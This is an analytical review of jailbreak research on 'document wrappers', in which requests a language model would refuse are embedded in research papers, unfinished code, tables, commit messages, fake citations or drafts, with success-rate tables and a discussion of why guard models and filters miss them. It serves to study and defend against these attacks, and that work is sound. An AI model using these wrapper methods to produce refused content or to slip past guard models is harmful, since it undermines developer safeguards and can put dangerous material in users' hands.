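# Professional Document Formats as Wrappers for Requests That AI Models Should Refuse

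## What a document wrapper is and why it might work

Developers train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some requests. A model that declines a plainly worded request will sometimes answer the same request inside a research paper, legal notice, code file, technical document or form. A *document wrapper* is a recognisable professional document of this kind, real or imitated, in which someone places a request that the model would refuse if asked plainly. The request inside is called the *embedded request*.

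As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to explain how to fold a paper crane. A user could ask for the steps directly. The user could also paste in a report on paper folding that is complete except for an empty section on the crane, and ask for a finished draft. Or the user could supply a workshop form that gives the item, the paper size and the instructor's name but leaves the box for folding steps blank.

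A satisfactory response contains the same folding steps in all three cases, so anyone who wanted a crane could use any of them. The *goal*, meaning what the prompt asks for, stays the same, but the *framing*, meaning how the prompt presents the goal, changes. The report and the form contain no question, but each has a purpose and a visible gap.

### Terms

A developer first trains a model to predict text from a huge body of writing, a stage called *pretraining*, and then trains it to follow instructions. *Safety training* teaches the model to avoid certain outputs, usually by adjusting it towards responses that human raters or another AI model preferred. This training aims for a *refusal* when a request is harmful, meaning that the model declines to give the content. A *false refusal* is a refusal of a legitimate request.

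A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attacker who replaces a prompt P that the model refuses with a modified prompt P′, and who succeeds if the reply answers P. *CCFC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the modified prompt as C∘I, where I is a prohibited instruction and C is a "contextual wrapper" around it. The attacker looks for the C that makes a violating response most probable. C can be any surrounding text, including a fictional story. A document wrapper is the special case in which C is a professional document. An attack is *static* if it reuses one fixed template and *adaptive* if the attacker rewrites it in response to refusals.

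*Prompt injection* can use the same documents for a different purpose. An attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads for someone else, such as an invoice that an office assistant must summarise, and the model follows them. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an injection. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies jailbreaking as one kind of direct prompting attack and indirect prompt injection as a separate class of attack.

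Two other models often accompany the one under attack. A *guard model* screens prompts or responses for harmful content while the system is running. A *judge model*, usually used in experiments, classifies responses as harmful or harmless. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that the judge classifies as having produced the harmful content.

Success rates from different studies often do not measure the same thing. Hu and colleagues used a list of stock refusal phrases instead of a judge model, and counted any response containing none of them as a success. Wei and colleagues labelled responses by hand, using a third label, "unclear", for replies that neither refused nor answered. When they wrote requests in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, GPT-4 answered 16% of them, refused 22% and gave an unclear reply to the other 62%. With a phrase list, the unclear replies could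 also have counted as successes, raising the rate to as much as 78%. Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Wei and colleagues' best single attack on GPT-4 worked on 94% of 32 test prompts, but the figure rises to 100% if the attacker may try 28 attacks on each prompt and needs only one to work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing rates that measure different things.

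### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and later classifications of jailbreaks still start from them.

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and these goals can conflict. A prompt can set them against each other. In one test, the prompt told the model to open its reply with an agreeable phrase. That instruction is harmless in itself, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then a very unlikely continuation. GPT-4 answered 22% of the harmful prompts this way, against 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting and 3% when the prompts stood alone. In another test, the prompt ruled out the usual wording of refusals, which raised GPT-4's rate to 25%. Inverting those rules lowered it to zero. With only 32 prompts,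 each one moves the rate by about three points, but the results fit this explanation because the effect depended on the particular instruction and not just on adding text.

Applied to documents, this explanation implies that a wrapper works mainly because the model tends to complete unfinished text. If nine boxes of a form are filled in, the natural continuation is to fill in the tenth, and a refusal there would be out of place. If this is right, an untidy form with no named source should work about as well as an official one. The effect should also be smaller when the user supplies the same document but only asks a question about it.

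*Mismatched generalisation* can occur because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to read and write in a format in which it was never trained to refuse. The clearest example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of harmful prompts when both the request and the reply were in Base64. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable because it could not handle the encoding. It answered 3% of the prompts and produced unclear output for 91%.

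The same experiments included formats much closer to professional documents. GPT-4 answered 38% of the harmful prompts when they asked for an encyclopaedia article, and 50% in a variant with a title. Two attacks that used JSON, a structured data format common in software, succeeded 34% and 53% of the time. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic announced about five weeks after GPT-4, refused all the encyclopaedia prompts and answered 9% and 0% of the JSON ones. So whether a format worked must have depended on how each company trained its model. These models date from 2023, and the prompts mostly asked for a document as output, which differs somewhat from placing a request inside one.

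If mismatched generalisation explains document wrappers, a wrapper's success should depend on how rare its format is in safety training. The format's prestige and whether the document has a gap to fill should not matter. Developers should be able to fix the weakness by adding refusals in that format to the training data, though perhaps only for that format.

Mismatched generalisation is harder to apply to a report in fluent English, which looks nothing like Base64. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreak methods against a filter built on a language model. Requests that resembled normal user queries tended to pass more often than requests with obvious anomalies. This result counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which stranger text always helps the attacker. It doesn't refute that version,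 because a filter that looks for suspicious prompts may behave differently from a model deciding whether to answer. A defender of mismatched generalisation can also reply that safety training contains reports and harmful requests, but few harmful requests inside reports. That reply is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because almost any successful wrapper can count as a combination that the training left out.

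Researchers also disagree on how to classify document wrappers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) places "for research" contexts under competing objectives, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) does the same with harmful requests posed as educational enquiries. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) groups the academic-research pretext with role play and fiction, but places instructions hidden in code comments, JSON fields or uploaded files under obfuscation, which it links to mismatched generalisation. A research paper with a request in its data appendix would fit all of these categories. The *Domain-Based Taxonomy* calls competing objectives and mismatched generalisation a prominent hypothesis and the underlying causes "insufficiently understood", which seems fair.

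### Learned trust in sources

A third possible explanation is that models learn during training to rely on some sources more than others, and so rely more on a document that looks like it comes from a reliable source.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* how ordinary training could produce such a habit. They trained a model on statements linking made-up aliases to famous people, each preceded by one of two random character strings. Statements after one string always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, while statements after the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same two strings, but no questions to check them against. The model absorbed more from the statements that followed the reliable string. The strings meant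 nothing beforehand, so the model must have learned their reliability from the data. The difference was small but grew with model size. The experiment tested what a model absorbs during training, not how it treats a document in a prompt.

Other experiments have tested how a named source affects which information models prefer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings and events, and varied the source named above each table. Eleven models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, but repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, changed only the source label on the same content and found strong preferences in several of 12 models.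 These preferences depended on the subject. Models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were medical and 19% when they were about computer vision. Telling the models to ignore the source mostly failed.

The evidence that a scholarly tone sways models is weaker than the evidence that a name on the document does. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that reading level and variety of vocabulary did not predict which paragraphs swayed a model's answer. Similarity between the paragraph and the question did, in every model except GPT-4. Those style measures are crude, and a text can have the reading level of a journal article without looking like one, but the result counts against the idea that scholarly prose persuades a model by itself.

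These findings all concern harmless choices, and accepting an agency's figure for a fictional building's height is very different from giving out dangerous instructions because an agency's name is on the page. *The Dark Side of Trust* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) studied refusals and called the effect "authority bias". It found that models complied with harmful requests more often when the requests came with references to academic papers or code repositories than with references to blog posts or news. The most effective kind of reference depended on the topic, and the paper suggests that this reflects where most of the pretraining data on each topic comes from. But the same observation can be explained almost as well without trust. If a certain kind of text appears mostly in code repositories, mentioning a repository makes that text a likelier continuation. *Paper Summary Attack* (2025)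 also argues that models treat academic-style text as authoritative, but the papers that worked best there were about language model safety, and the topic should not have mattered so much if academic authority were the whole explanation.

The trust explanation makes predictions that the other two do not. The crane form should work better with a ministry's name at the top than with a stranger's, even if the layout and the blank box are identical. It should also work better with the name of a ministry of culture than with that of a ministry of fisheries. Removing the name should make the form less effective.

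### A model of goal and framing

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) offers a compact notation for how a model can refuse a goal in one framing and comply with the same goal in another. The notation comes from research on human decisions, where people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality" although the facts are the same.

A prompt combines a goal G and a framing F. The goal fixes a task, and carrying out the task brings a reward r and a penalty b. Both are lists with one entry for each consideration that bears on the decision. The framing supplies a list of weights, w(F), which sets how much each consideration counts. The model complies when

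w(F)·(r − b) > U

where U is a threshold that safety training has set. The dot means: multiply each entry of r − b by its weight, then add up the results.

Take two considerations, with made-up numbers. The crane instructions score +4 for usefulness and −6 for danger, and the threshold is 0.

| Framing | Weight on usefulness | Weight on danger | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1 | 1 | 4 − 6 = −2 | Refuse |
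| Framing that stresses danger | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 − 4.2 = −3 | Refuse |
| Framing that stresses usefulness | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.8 − 1.8 = +1 | Comply |

The payoffs +4 and −6 are the same in every row because they depend on the goal. Farzam and colleagues call the plain question a "null framing" and set all its weights to 1. If the two weights must add up to 1, and w is the weight on usefulness, the score is 4w − 6(1 − w), or 10w − 6, and the decision flips once w passes 0.6. If the task is more dangerous and the −6 becomes −20, w has to pass 0.83. Under this model, a framing strong enough for a mildly harmful request may fail on a very harmful one, which an experiment could check.

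Farzam and colleagues assumed this arrangement and did not measure the weights, though they built a detector on the idea that goal and framing leave separate traces inside a model. The explanation is loose because anyone can choose weights afterwards to account for any reversal. It fits all three explanations above: a blank box raises the weight on usefulness, an unfamiliar format pushes the weight on danger towards zero, and a ministry's letterhead could do either. The formula also assumes that the model has identified the goal correctly. If a long document leads the model to misread what the user wants, the error is in r − b, and the weights may be sensible. A genuine letterhead that gives a real reason to comply also changes r − b, because it changes how much harm to expect from an answer.

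The formula is useful because it makes testers decide what to hold fixed. A fair test of a document wrapper keeps the goal constant and varies the document. If the plain version asks for folding steps and the wrapped version asks for a history of folding, a higher answer rate doesn't show whether the wrapper had any effect, because the goal changed too.

### Hiding, authorising and completing

A document wrapper might work in three ways, which studies often treat as one. It might hide the request, make the request look authorised, or turn answering a question into completing a task. The crane form could do all three at once, because it places the box for folding steps among twenty others, has a ministry's name at the top, and leaves a blank to fill.

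If a wrapper works by hiding the request, the model should fail to recognise it. A researcher can test this by separately asking the model what completing the form would produce. If the model correctly names the folding steps and still fills them in, concealment is not the explanation. The test is imperfect, because a model may recognise a request when asked about it but not while filling in the form.

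The natural way to test whether apparent authorisation makes the wrapper work is to keep the layout and the blank box the same and change only who issued the form. If an anonymous form works as well as an official one, authority explains little of the effect.

To isolate task completion, the researcher can keep the whole document, including the letterhead, and change only the final instruction. In one version the model fills in the box, and in the other it answers a direct question about how to fold a crane. A large difference between the results would point to competing objectives, while a small one would suggest that the surrounding text matters more than the form of the reply.

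The taxonomy by Giarrusso and colleagues covers each of these. Embedded prompting, their term for instructions placed in files and data fields, falls mainly under hiding. Appeals to authority and claims of special privileges fall under authorisation. Completion is split between "instruction masking", where the user asks the model to summarise, rephrase or extend harmful text, and "task deflection", where the user asks for code or another technical product that achieves the harmful end.

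Their data also show that these rarely occur separately in practice. They had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, and labelled the techniques in 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. Most conversations carried several labels. A benign context, such as a claim of academic research, was the technique students most often used alone, and the only one to appear in at least one successful attack on each of the nine tasks. Encoding and obfuscation, the family that includes embedded prompting, had the lowest success rate of the seven families at 9.4%, compared with 6.4% for conversations with no technique. The labels overlap too much for these rates to show whether hiding a request matters less than giving it a respectable purpose. The obfuscation family also includes misspellings and foreign alphabets, which a small model may fail to read.

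## Attack experiments with research papers, code and forms

Unlike the students who attacked Minerva-7B, researchers who automate an attack can run it with and without each of its parts. Most of the experiments with code, tables and research papers date from 2023 to 2025, and companies have since replaced nearly all the models tested. The success rates are therefore out of date, but comparisons within each experiment still help explain why document wrappers work.

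### Unfinished code, tables and stories

In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2023) built ReNeLLM, an early automated attack with two steps. A language model first rewrote the harmful request, for example by shortening it or misspelling its sensitive words. The attack then placed the result in one of three unfinished texts: code to complete, a table to fill in, or a story to continue. The researchers chose these because they are common in training data and leave blanks. The table most resembles the crane form.

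The requests came from AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 judged the responses. To find out what each part contributed, the researchers also tested plain requests, reworded requests without a wrapper, and code completion without rewording. These are the success rates for six of the seven models:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
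|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Misspelled request | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Code completion | 95.4% | 14.8% | 62.3% | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Code completion with misspelling | 90.2% | 37.5% | 85.2% | 26.9% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Full attack | 86.9% | 58.9% | 90.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 62.8% |

GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 2% of the plain requests, but 95.4% of the same requests when they were placed inside unfinished code. For Claude 1, the rate rose from zero to 62.3%. Since the requests had the same goal, the wrapper must have caused the change. But code completion alone had almost no effect on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The 7B version answered fewer than 1% of requests with either misspelling or code completion alone, but 22.7% with both. Perhaps Llama 2 had learned to refuse requests containing certain words,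 whatever surrounded them, so the wrapper could work only once those words were gone. The results in the table are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

Unlike the other rows, the bottom row measures what a search can find, which is more than a single document achieves. The full attack tried combinations until one worked on Claude 2, and the researchers then used the resulting prompts on the other models. When the attacker could try six prompts per request and needed only one to work, the success rate was at least 94% on every model.

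Ding and colleagues also tested whether the attack prompts hid their harmful intent, by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to screen the finished prompts separately from answering them. GPT-3.5 caught only 17.7%, so concealment could explain much of its failure. GPT-4 caught 89.4% but had answered 58.9% when given them as ordinary tasks, so its failures were usually not due to an inability to recognise the request.

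An experiment with added safety instructions supports the same conclusion. When the instructions told GPT-4 only to be useful, the attack succeeded 74.7% of the time. Telling it to put safety first lowered the success rate to 4.9%. The same instruction had much less effect on GPT-3.5, lowering the rate from 95.9% to 82.1%, but a further reminder to examine the prompt lowered it to 3.3%. This last result is hard to reconcile with GPT-3.5's poor record at screening. A model told to look for danger may refuse more requests of every kind, and this experiment tested only attack prompts.

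The same paper offers a direct test of mismatched generalisation, which predicts that training a model to refuse in one format should fix that format and perhaps no other. Ding and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B extra safety training that included harmful code-completion examples. The success rate of table-filling attacks then fell from 100% to zero, while text continuation still worked 88.1% of the time. The training carried over to another structured format but hardly at all to prose. This roughly fits the prediction, though it comes from one model and one round of training.

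### Requests moved into a commit message

Code also gives an attacker several places to put a request. When programmers save a change to software, they attach a *commit message*, a short note describing the change. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack called CodeJailbreaker, which gave a model an innocuous instruction to update some code and described the harmful function in the commit message. The paper compared this attack with openly malicious coding prompts from RMCBench, an existing benchmark, on seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0.

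In the experiment's three tasks, the model had to write a program from a description, write the body of a function from its first line, or fill a gap in otherwise complete code. The researchers counted any response other than a refusal as a successful attack. They also reported a stricter measure, the share of responses whose code matched the harmful description. The table gives averages over the seven models.

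| Task | Prompts | Not refused: open request | Not refused: commit message | Matching code: open request | Matching code: commit message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 182 | 49.37% | 79.12% | 42.62% | 64.76% |
| Function body | 36 | 75.39% | 92.06% | 64.28% | 82.94% |
| Gap in code | 64 | 96.20% | 98.21% | 74.77% | 79.24% |

The commit message helped most when the model had to write a whole program, and hardly at all when it only had to fill a gap. The success rate of open requests rose from 49% to 75% to 96% as the prompt supplied more of the code. The comparison is rough because the three tasks used different requests, but it suggests that partly written code is an effective wrapper even when the request is not hidden. This fits the idea that models tend to finish what is unfinished.

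On whole programs, the commit message raised GPT-4's rate from 36% to 81% but, contrary to the averages, lowered the rate for CodeLlama 13B, a model built for programming, from 50% to 45%. CodeLlama and the other programming model often accepted the task and then returned an empty function. They did this 97 times between them, compared with 16 times for the five general models combined. The stricter measure matters because an empty function is useless to an attacker.

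Besides moving the request, the attack gave the model the role of a software maintainer and told it to return code without any introduction. Wei and colleagues had already found that ruling out the usual wording of a refusal was enough to raise the success rate of attacks on GPT-4. So the experiment shows that the combination works better than an open request, but not how much of the gain came from the commit message.

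DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses and was also one of the seven models under attack. The researchers checked 91 of its judgements by hand and found that it was right 94.5% of the time about whether the code matched the harmful description. It had classified all 91 responses as non-refusals, so the check could not measure how often it had mistaken a non-refusal for a refusal.

### Invented citations and scientific arguments

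A wrapper can be as short as a citation. Yang and colleagues compared different kinds of source in their work on authority bias, then used their findings to build an attack called DarkCite. It generates a fake reference that suits the topic of the request, such as a journal article or a code repository, and prompts the model to summarise the methods in it. Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku answered none of the AdvBench requests when asked directly. With the citations, the success rate was 76% on Llama 2, 97% on GPT-3.5 and 83% on GPT-4. The average over the four models was 66%, so the rate for Claude 3 Haiku was at most about 10%.

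The direct requests got one try each, while the citation attack got three and needed only one to succeed. Extra tries can't account for a rise from zero to 97%, but other differences between the prompts could. The attack reworded the request neutrally, turned it into a summarising task and told the model that it had already studied the source. Any of these changes might have worked without a citation.

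The comparison between kinds of source comes closer to isolating the effect of authority, but it has a problem too. In the two examples Yang and colleagues print, the invented journal article is titled as a full guide to the harmful activity, while the invented social media post only announces a news report about it. If the other citations differed in the same way, the academic ones described the desired answer better as well as sounding more reputable. The paper's printed example of a compliant answer is also rather thin, and mostly names the general stages of the activity.

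Two further results make misplaced trust seem an incomplete explanation. The researchers compared the word probabilities in a model's responses to prompts with no citation, with a citation, and with a full document attached. Responses to citations resembled responses to full documents, and the researchers suggest that a citation acts as a cue for text the model absorbed in training. But the references were invented, so the cited articles could not have been in the training data. The citation could only have been a cue for a type of text, which is close to the completion explanation.

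As a defence, the researchers told four models to check whether the cited source was authentic, which raised the share of attacks the models resisted from 11% to 52%. Telling them to check the reference for harmful content raised it to 74%. For GPT-4, the rates with these instructions were 53% and 99% respectively. If the main problem were that models believed fake sources, telling them to doubt the source should have worked at least as well as telling them to look for harm.

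Ge, Kirtane and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language*, used the contents of papers, not just citations, to argue for the harmful behaviour. They collected real psychology and social science papers that discuss possible benefits of stereotypes, such as quicker judgements, and had GPT-4o write a summary that covered only the benefits. They put this summary before an instruction to continue a conversation with a strongly stereotyped reply. GPT-4 then rated the bias in each reply from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme), and its ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 100.

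GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both scored 0 without the summary, and 1.71 and 2.31 with it. Across the seven models tested, scores with the summary ranged from 1.09 for GPT-4 to 3.26 for Gemini. These are average severity scores, so they can't be compared directly with the success rates of other attacks. Claude and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, have no scores because they did not produce the summaries that the method required. This doesn't show that they would resist the attack, since an attacker could have supplied a summary written by another model.

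The researchers repeated the experiment with invented papers, using language models to write the titles and abstracts and adding the names of well-known scholars and journals. The score fell from 1.09 to 0.57 for GPT-4, barely moved for Llama 3.1 405B, and rose for GPT-4o. The size of that rise is doubtful because the researchers report an overall score of 2.56 for GPT-4o, but its scores for the four kinds of stereotype average 2.25. The arguments for stereotypes were also blunter in the invented papers than in the real ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authenticity. It does show that an attacker doesn't need to find real research.

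Ge and colleagues also removed one feature at a time from the summaries of real papers. GPT-4o's scores fell when they removed the names of the authors or journals, and rose slightly when they rewrote the summary in language for schoolchildren. Neither change made much difference to GPT-4o-mini. In research on harmless choices, a source's name influenced models and a scholarly style did not. The GPT-4o result is among the few that show the same pattern for harmful output.

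These summaries, though, contained arguments for what the prompt requested, so they were much more than wrappers. The prompt also included a statement that the research had persuaded the model. To test the academic format alone, an experimenter would use papers unrelated to the request.

### Papers from six fields

*Paper Summary Attack* included such a test. The researchers took ten papers from each of six fields and had GPT-4o summarise them section by section, keeping the structure of the original. They placed a harmful request in an example section near the end and asked four models to complete it. The success rates were:

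| Field of the paper | Llama 3.1 8B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.2% | 42.8% | 45.6% | 0% |
| Chemistry | 25.6% | 32.4% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Psychology | 18.9% | 47.2% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Biology | 16.8% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Geography | 14.1% | 62.3% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Language model safety | 28.0% | 72.9% | 52.5% | 25.8% |

Safety papers worked best on every model, although on Llama 3.1 they were only slightly better than chemistry papers. The researchers suggest that safety papers give the model examples of attacks to reuse. Claude's results don't fit this explanation well, because papers about attacks failed on Claude and every success came from a paper about alignment or defence.

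The other rows count against the idea that models defer to academic writing as such. All the papers had the same academic structure, yet GPT-4o complied 45.6% of the time with physics papers and 6.1% with biology papers. Among the five other sciences, Vicuna, an older open model with weak safety training, was most vulnerable to geography papers, while GPT-4o was least vulnerable to them. With ten papers per field, a few unusual papers could have produced some of these differences. But if the academic format were the main cause of compliance, the rates should be much more similar across fields.

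The table also has no row for the plain request without a paper, so it can't show how much any of the papers helped. GPT-4o's 5% to 7% with psychology, biology and geography papers might be no higher than its rate with no paper, or even lower if an irrelevant paper distracted the model from the request. Vicuna might have answered many of these requests even without a paper.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. The judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and the paper defines a success as a score of 5. If 25.6% of Llama 3.1's responses to chemistry papers scored 5, the average score would be at least 2.02, but the paper gives 1.12. Six of the 24 entries have this problem, including Claude's 25.8%. Unless this preliminary test counted successes in some other way, those entries contain errors, and small differences in the table mean little.

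### Attack papers, defence papers and the label swap

The main experiment used only safety papers, divided into those about attacking language models and those about defending them. The researchers drew 100 harmful questions from the AdvBench and JailbreakBench benchmarks. For each question, they tried six papers of one type, one from each of six subcategories, and counted a success if any of the six worked. They also tested whether Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, would block the prompts.

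| Model | Attack papers | Attack papers, with Llama Guard | Defence papers | Defence papers, with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | not tested | 97% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 44% | 43% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 7% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98% | 68% | 78% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 76% | 98% | 95% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied on none of the 100 questions with attack papers and on 97 with defence papers. GPT-4o complied on 92% with attack papers and 43% with defence papers. The questions and the academic format were the same for both types of paper, so something about the type of paper must have made a large difference, in opposite directions for the two models.

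The difference in effectiveness between attack and defence papers could still have come from the text itself, since the two kinds of paper use different vocabulary, describe different methods and give different examples. To test this, the researchers kept the summaries but swapped the labels, presenting attack papers as defence papers and vice versa. On Llama 3.1, which had been far more vulnerable to defence papers, the swap made the attack summaries markedly more effective and the defence summaries substantially less effective. The paper reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, presumably with the direction reversed for GPT-4o.

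This comparison is the study's best evidence that presentation matters. The researchers changed only the description of the document, a small part of the framing F. The request (the goal G), the summary around it and the gap to fill stayed the same. No other comparison in the paper changes so little. Papers from different fields, and papers of the two types under their true labels, differ in thousands of words, any of which might have affected the model.

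Swapping the labels changed the paper's stated purpose but hardly changed its authority, since both labels describe a research paper on AI safety. The result therefore doesn't show that models defer to academic authority. A paper about defence has an obvious reason to include an example of what it defends against, and perhaps Llama 3.1 and Claude treated the harmful example as a normal part of such a paper. Attack papers worked better on GPT-4o, so this can't be a general rule. The difference looks more like a side effect of how each company trained its model, much as Claude v1.3 and GPT-4 had differed over encyclopaedia articles and JSON.

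Llama Guard's results deserve more discussion than they get in the paper. The guard model screened the same 100 questions embedded in attack papers and in defence papers. It lowered the success rate by 24 to 48 points with attack papers, but by only one to four with defence papers. A guard that identified the embedded request should have caught it about equally often in either kind of paper, so Llama Guard seems to have reacted largely to the surrounding text. It may have flagged the attack papers themselves. Running the same papers through the guard with a harmless question inside would have settled this and measured how many false alarms a security researcher might face.

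The researchers tried two other screens. One was a *perplexity filter*, which blocks text that a language model assigns a low probability, such as gibberish. It lowered the success rate by at most eight points, which is unsurprising because the wrapper is written in fluent English. OpenAI's moderation service lowered the rate by between 2 and 17 points and, unlike Llama Guard, was not biased towards catching attack papers.

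To explain why the attack works, the researchers also examined the middle layers of Llama 2 with the *logit lens*. This technique converts the calculations at an intermediate layer of a language model into the words that the model would produce if it stopped there. Earlier work had found that harmful requests bring up words of refusal in the middle layers, such as "Sorry", while harmless requests bring up words such as "Sure". With the paper summaries, the leading words were all positive or neutral, while other jailbreaks produced a mixture. The researchers conclude that the model had classed the request as harmless.

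That conclusion goes further than the evidence. For the other jailbreaks, the analysis used 100 prompts per attack that had already succeeded, and the paper describes no comparison with wrapped requests that Llama 2 refused. A model about to comply will naturally lean towards agreeable words. Those words could mean that Llama 2 did not detect the harm, or that it detected the harm and was going to complete the section anyway. Telling these apart requires separately measuring whether the model recognises harm.

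### Attempts and judges

The 97% for Claude is the share of questions for which at least one of six tries worked, so the success rate per prompt could be much lower. If each try had the same independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of six works would be 1 − (1 − p)⁶. To reach 97%, p would need to be only 44%, and to reach GPT-4o's 43% with defence papers, about 9%. Real tries are not independent, because some questions are harder and some papers work better than others, but the calculation shows how much allowing six tries can raise the reported success rate.

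The extra tries matter less for Claude than this suggests, because the contrast between defence and attack papers remains without counting the best of six. The researchers also scored each subcategory of paper separately, on a scale where 10 means that all ten questions in a risk category succeeded. On Claude, three subcategories of defence paper scored between 8.0 and 9.8, while attack papers mostly scored 0.

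A harder problem to fix is that GPT-4o alone decided which responses were harmful, although it had also written the paper summaries and was one of the models under attack. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* how much results can depend on the choice of judge. They sent 3,520 jailbreak prompts for malicious software to 29 models and had three judge models score the same responses. The average refusal rate was 45% according to GPT-4o, 63% according to GPT-4o-mini and 41% according to Llama 3.3. On 300 responses labelled by human experts, GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 90% of the time on whether the model had refused, while GPT-4o-mini agreed 74% of the time.

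Differences between judges could easily change the ranking of two attacks from different papers that are 15 points apart, but they can't explain a gap as wide as 0% to 97%. A judge could also distort a comparison within one study if its scores depended on the style of the response. For example, the same steps may read as more responsible in a section of a defence paper than in an attack paper. *Paper Summary Attack* reports no human check that would detect this.

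Of the 11 jailbreaks Li and colleagues tested, the most successful replaced the malicious words in a request with harmless ones, and models refused only 32% of the resulting prompts. Document-like wrappers, such as placing the request in a nested scenario, were less effective. The comparison somewhat favors word replacement, since softening the words may also soften the goal, and a program that satisfies the milder request may be of little use to an attacker. Still, the result suggests that wording can matter as much as the surrounding document, as Ding and colleagues' results on Llama 2 had two years earlier.

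### The plain request restored, on later models

*HarDBench* (Kim, Han and Chang, 2026) includes a comparison that *Paper Summary Attack* lacks. It tested eight models with 400 prompts about explosives, drugs, weapons and cyberattacks, in three versions: a plain harmful question, an unfinished draft on the same subject with no instruction, and the same draft with an editing task that asked the model to clarify and expand it. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

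| Model | Plain question | Draft alone | Draft with editing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.75% | 30.25% | 80.50% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.50% | 38.75% | 85.25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.25% | 39.25% | 99.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 27.00% | 26.75% | 84.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 37.75% | 37.50% | 96.25% |
| GPT-4o | 17.75% | 23.50% | 96.75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.50% | 11.00% | 86.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.25% | 17.75% | 87.50% |

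The plain questions succeeded surprisingly often, so a study of wrappers needs to include them as a baseline. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full wrapper succeeded 87.5% of the time, but the plain questions already succeeded 62.25% of the time. The wrapper made a much larger difference for GPT-4o.

On five of the eight models, the draft alone (middle column) did no better than the plain question, and on both Gemini models it did much worse. Adding the editing task raised the rate to at least 80% on every model. The harmful subject was visible throughout, so hiding it can't explain the rise. Both versions used the same drafts, which had no letterhead or famous names to suggest authority. That leaves the task of improving and completing a text as the explanation.

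However, the editing task also told the model to add missing quantities and expand the procedure, and the judge's rubric took account of how specific the harmful information was. A model given the draft with no instruction might reasonably comment on it or ask what to do with it, and that reply would score low without being a refusal. Part of the rise therefore reflects a clearer and more demanding goal. A better control would give the model the same draft and ask directly for the missing details. Kim and colleagues' experiment still comes closer to isolating task completion than the earlier attacks did, and its result fits Ouyang and colleagues' finding that models rarely refused to fill a gap in code.

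Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer in these experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more of the questions asked without a wrapper than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did, and it was just as vulnerable to the full wrapper. Li and colleagues tested reasoning models and found that OpenAI's o1-preview refused 77% of the jailbreak prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 refused 34%. Both were new at the time, so the difference probably comes from their safety training.

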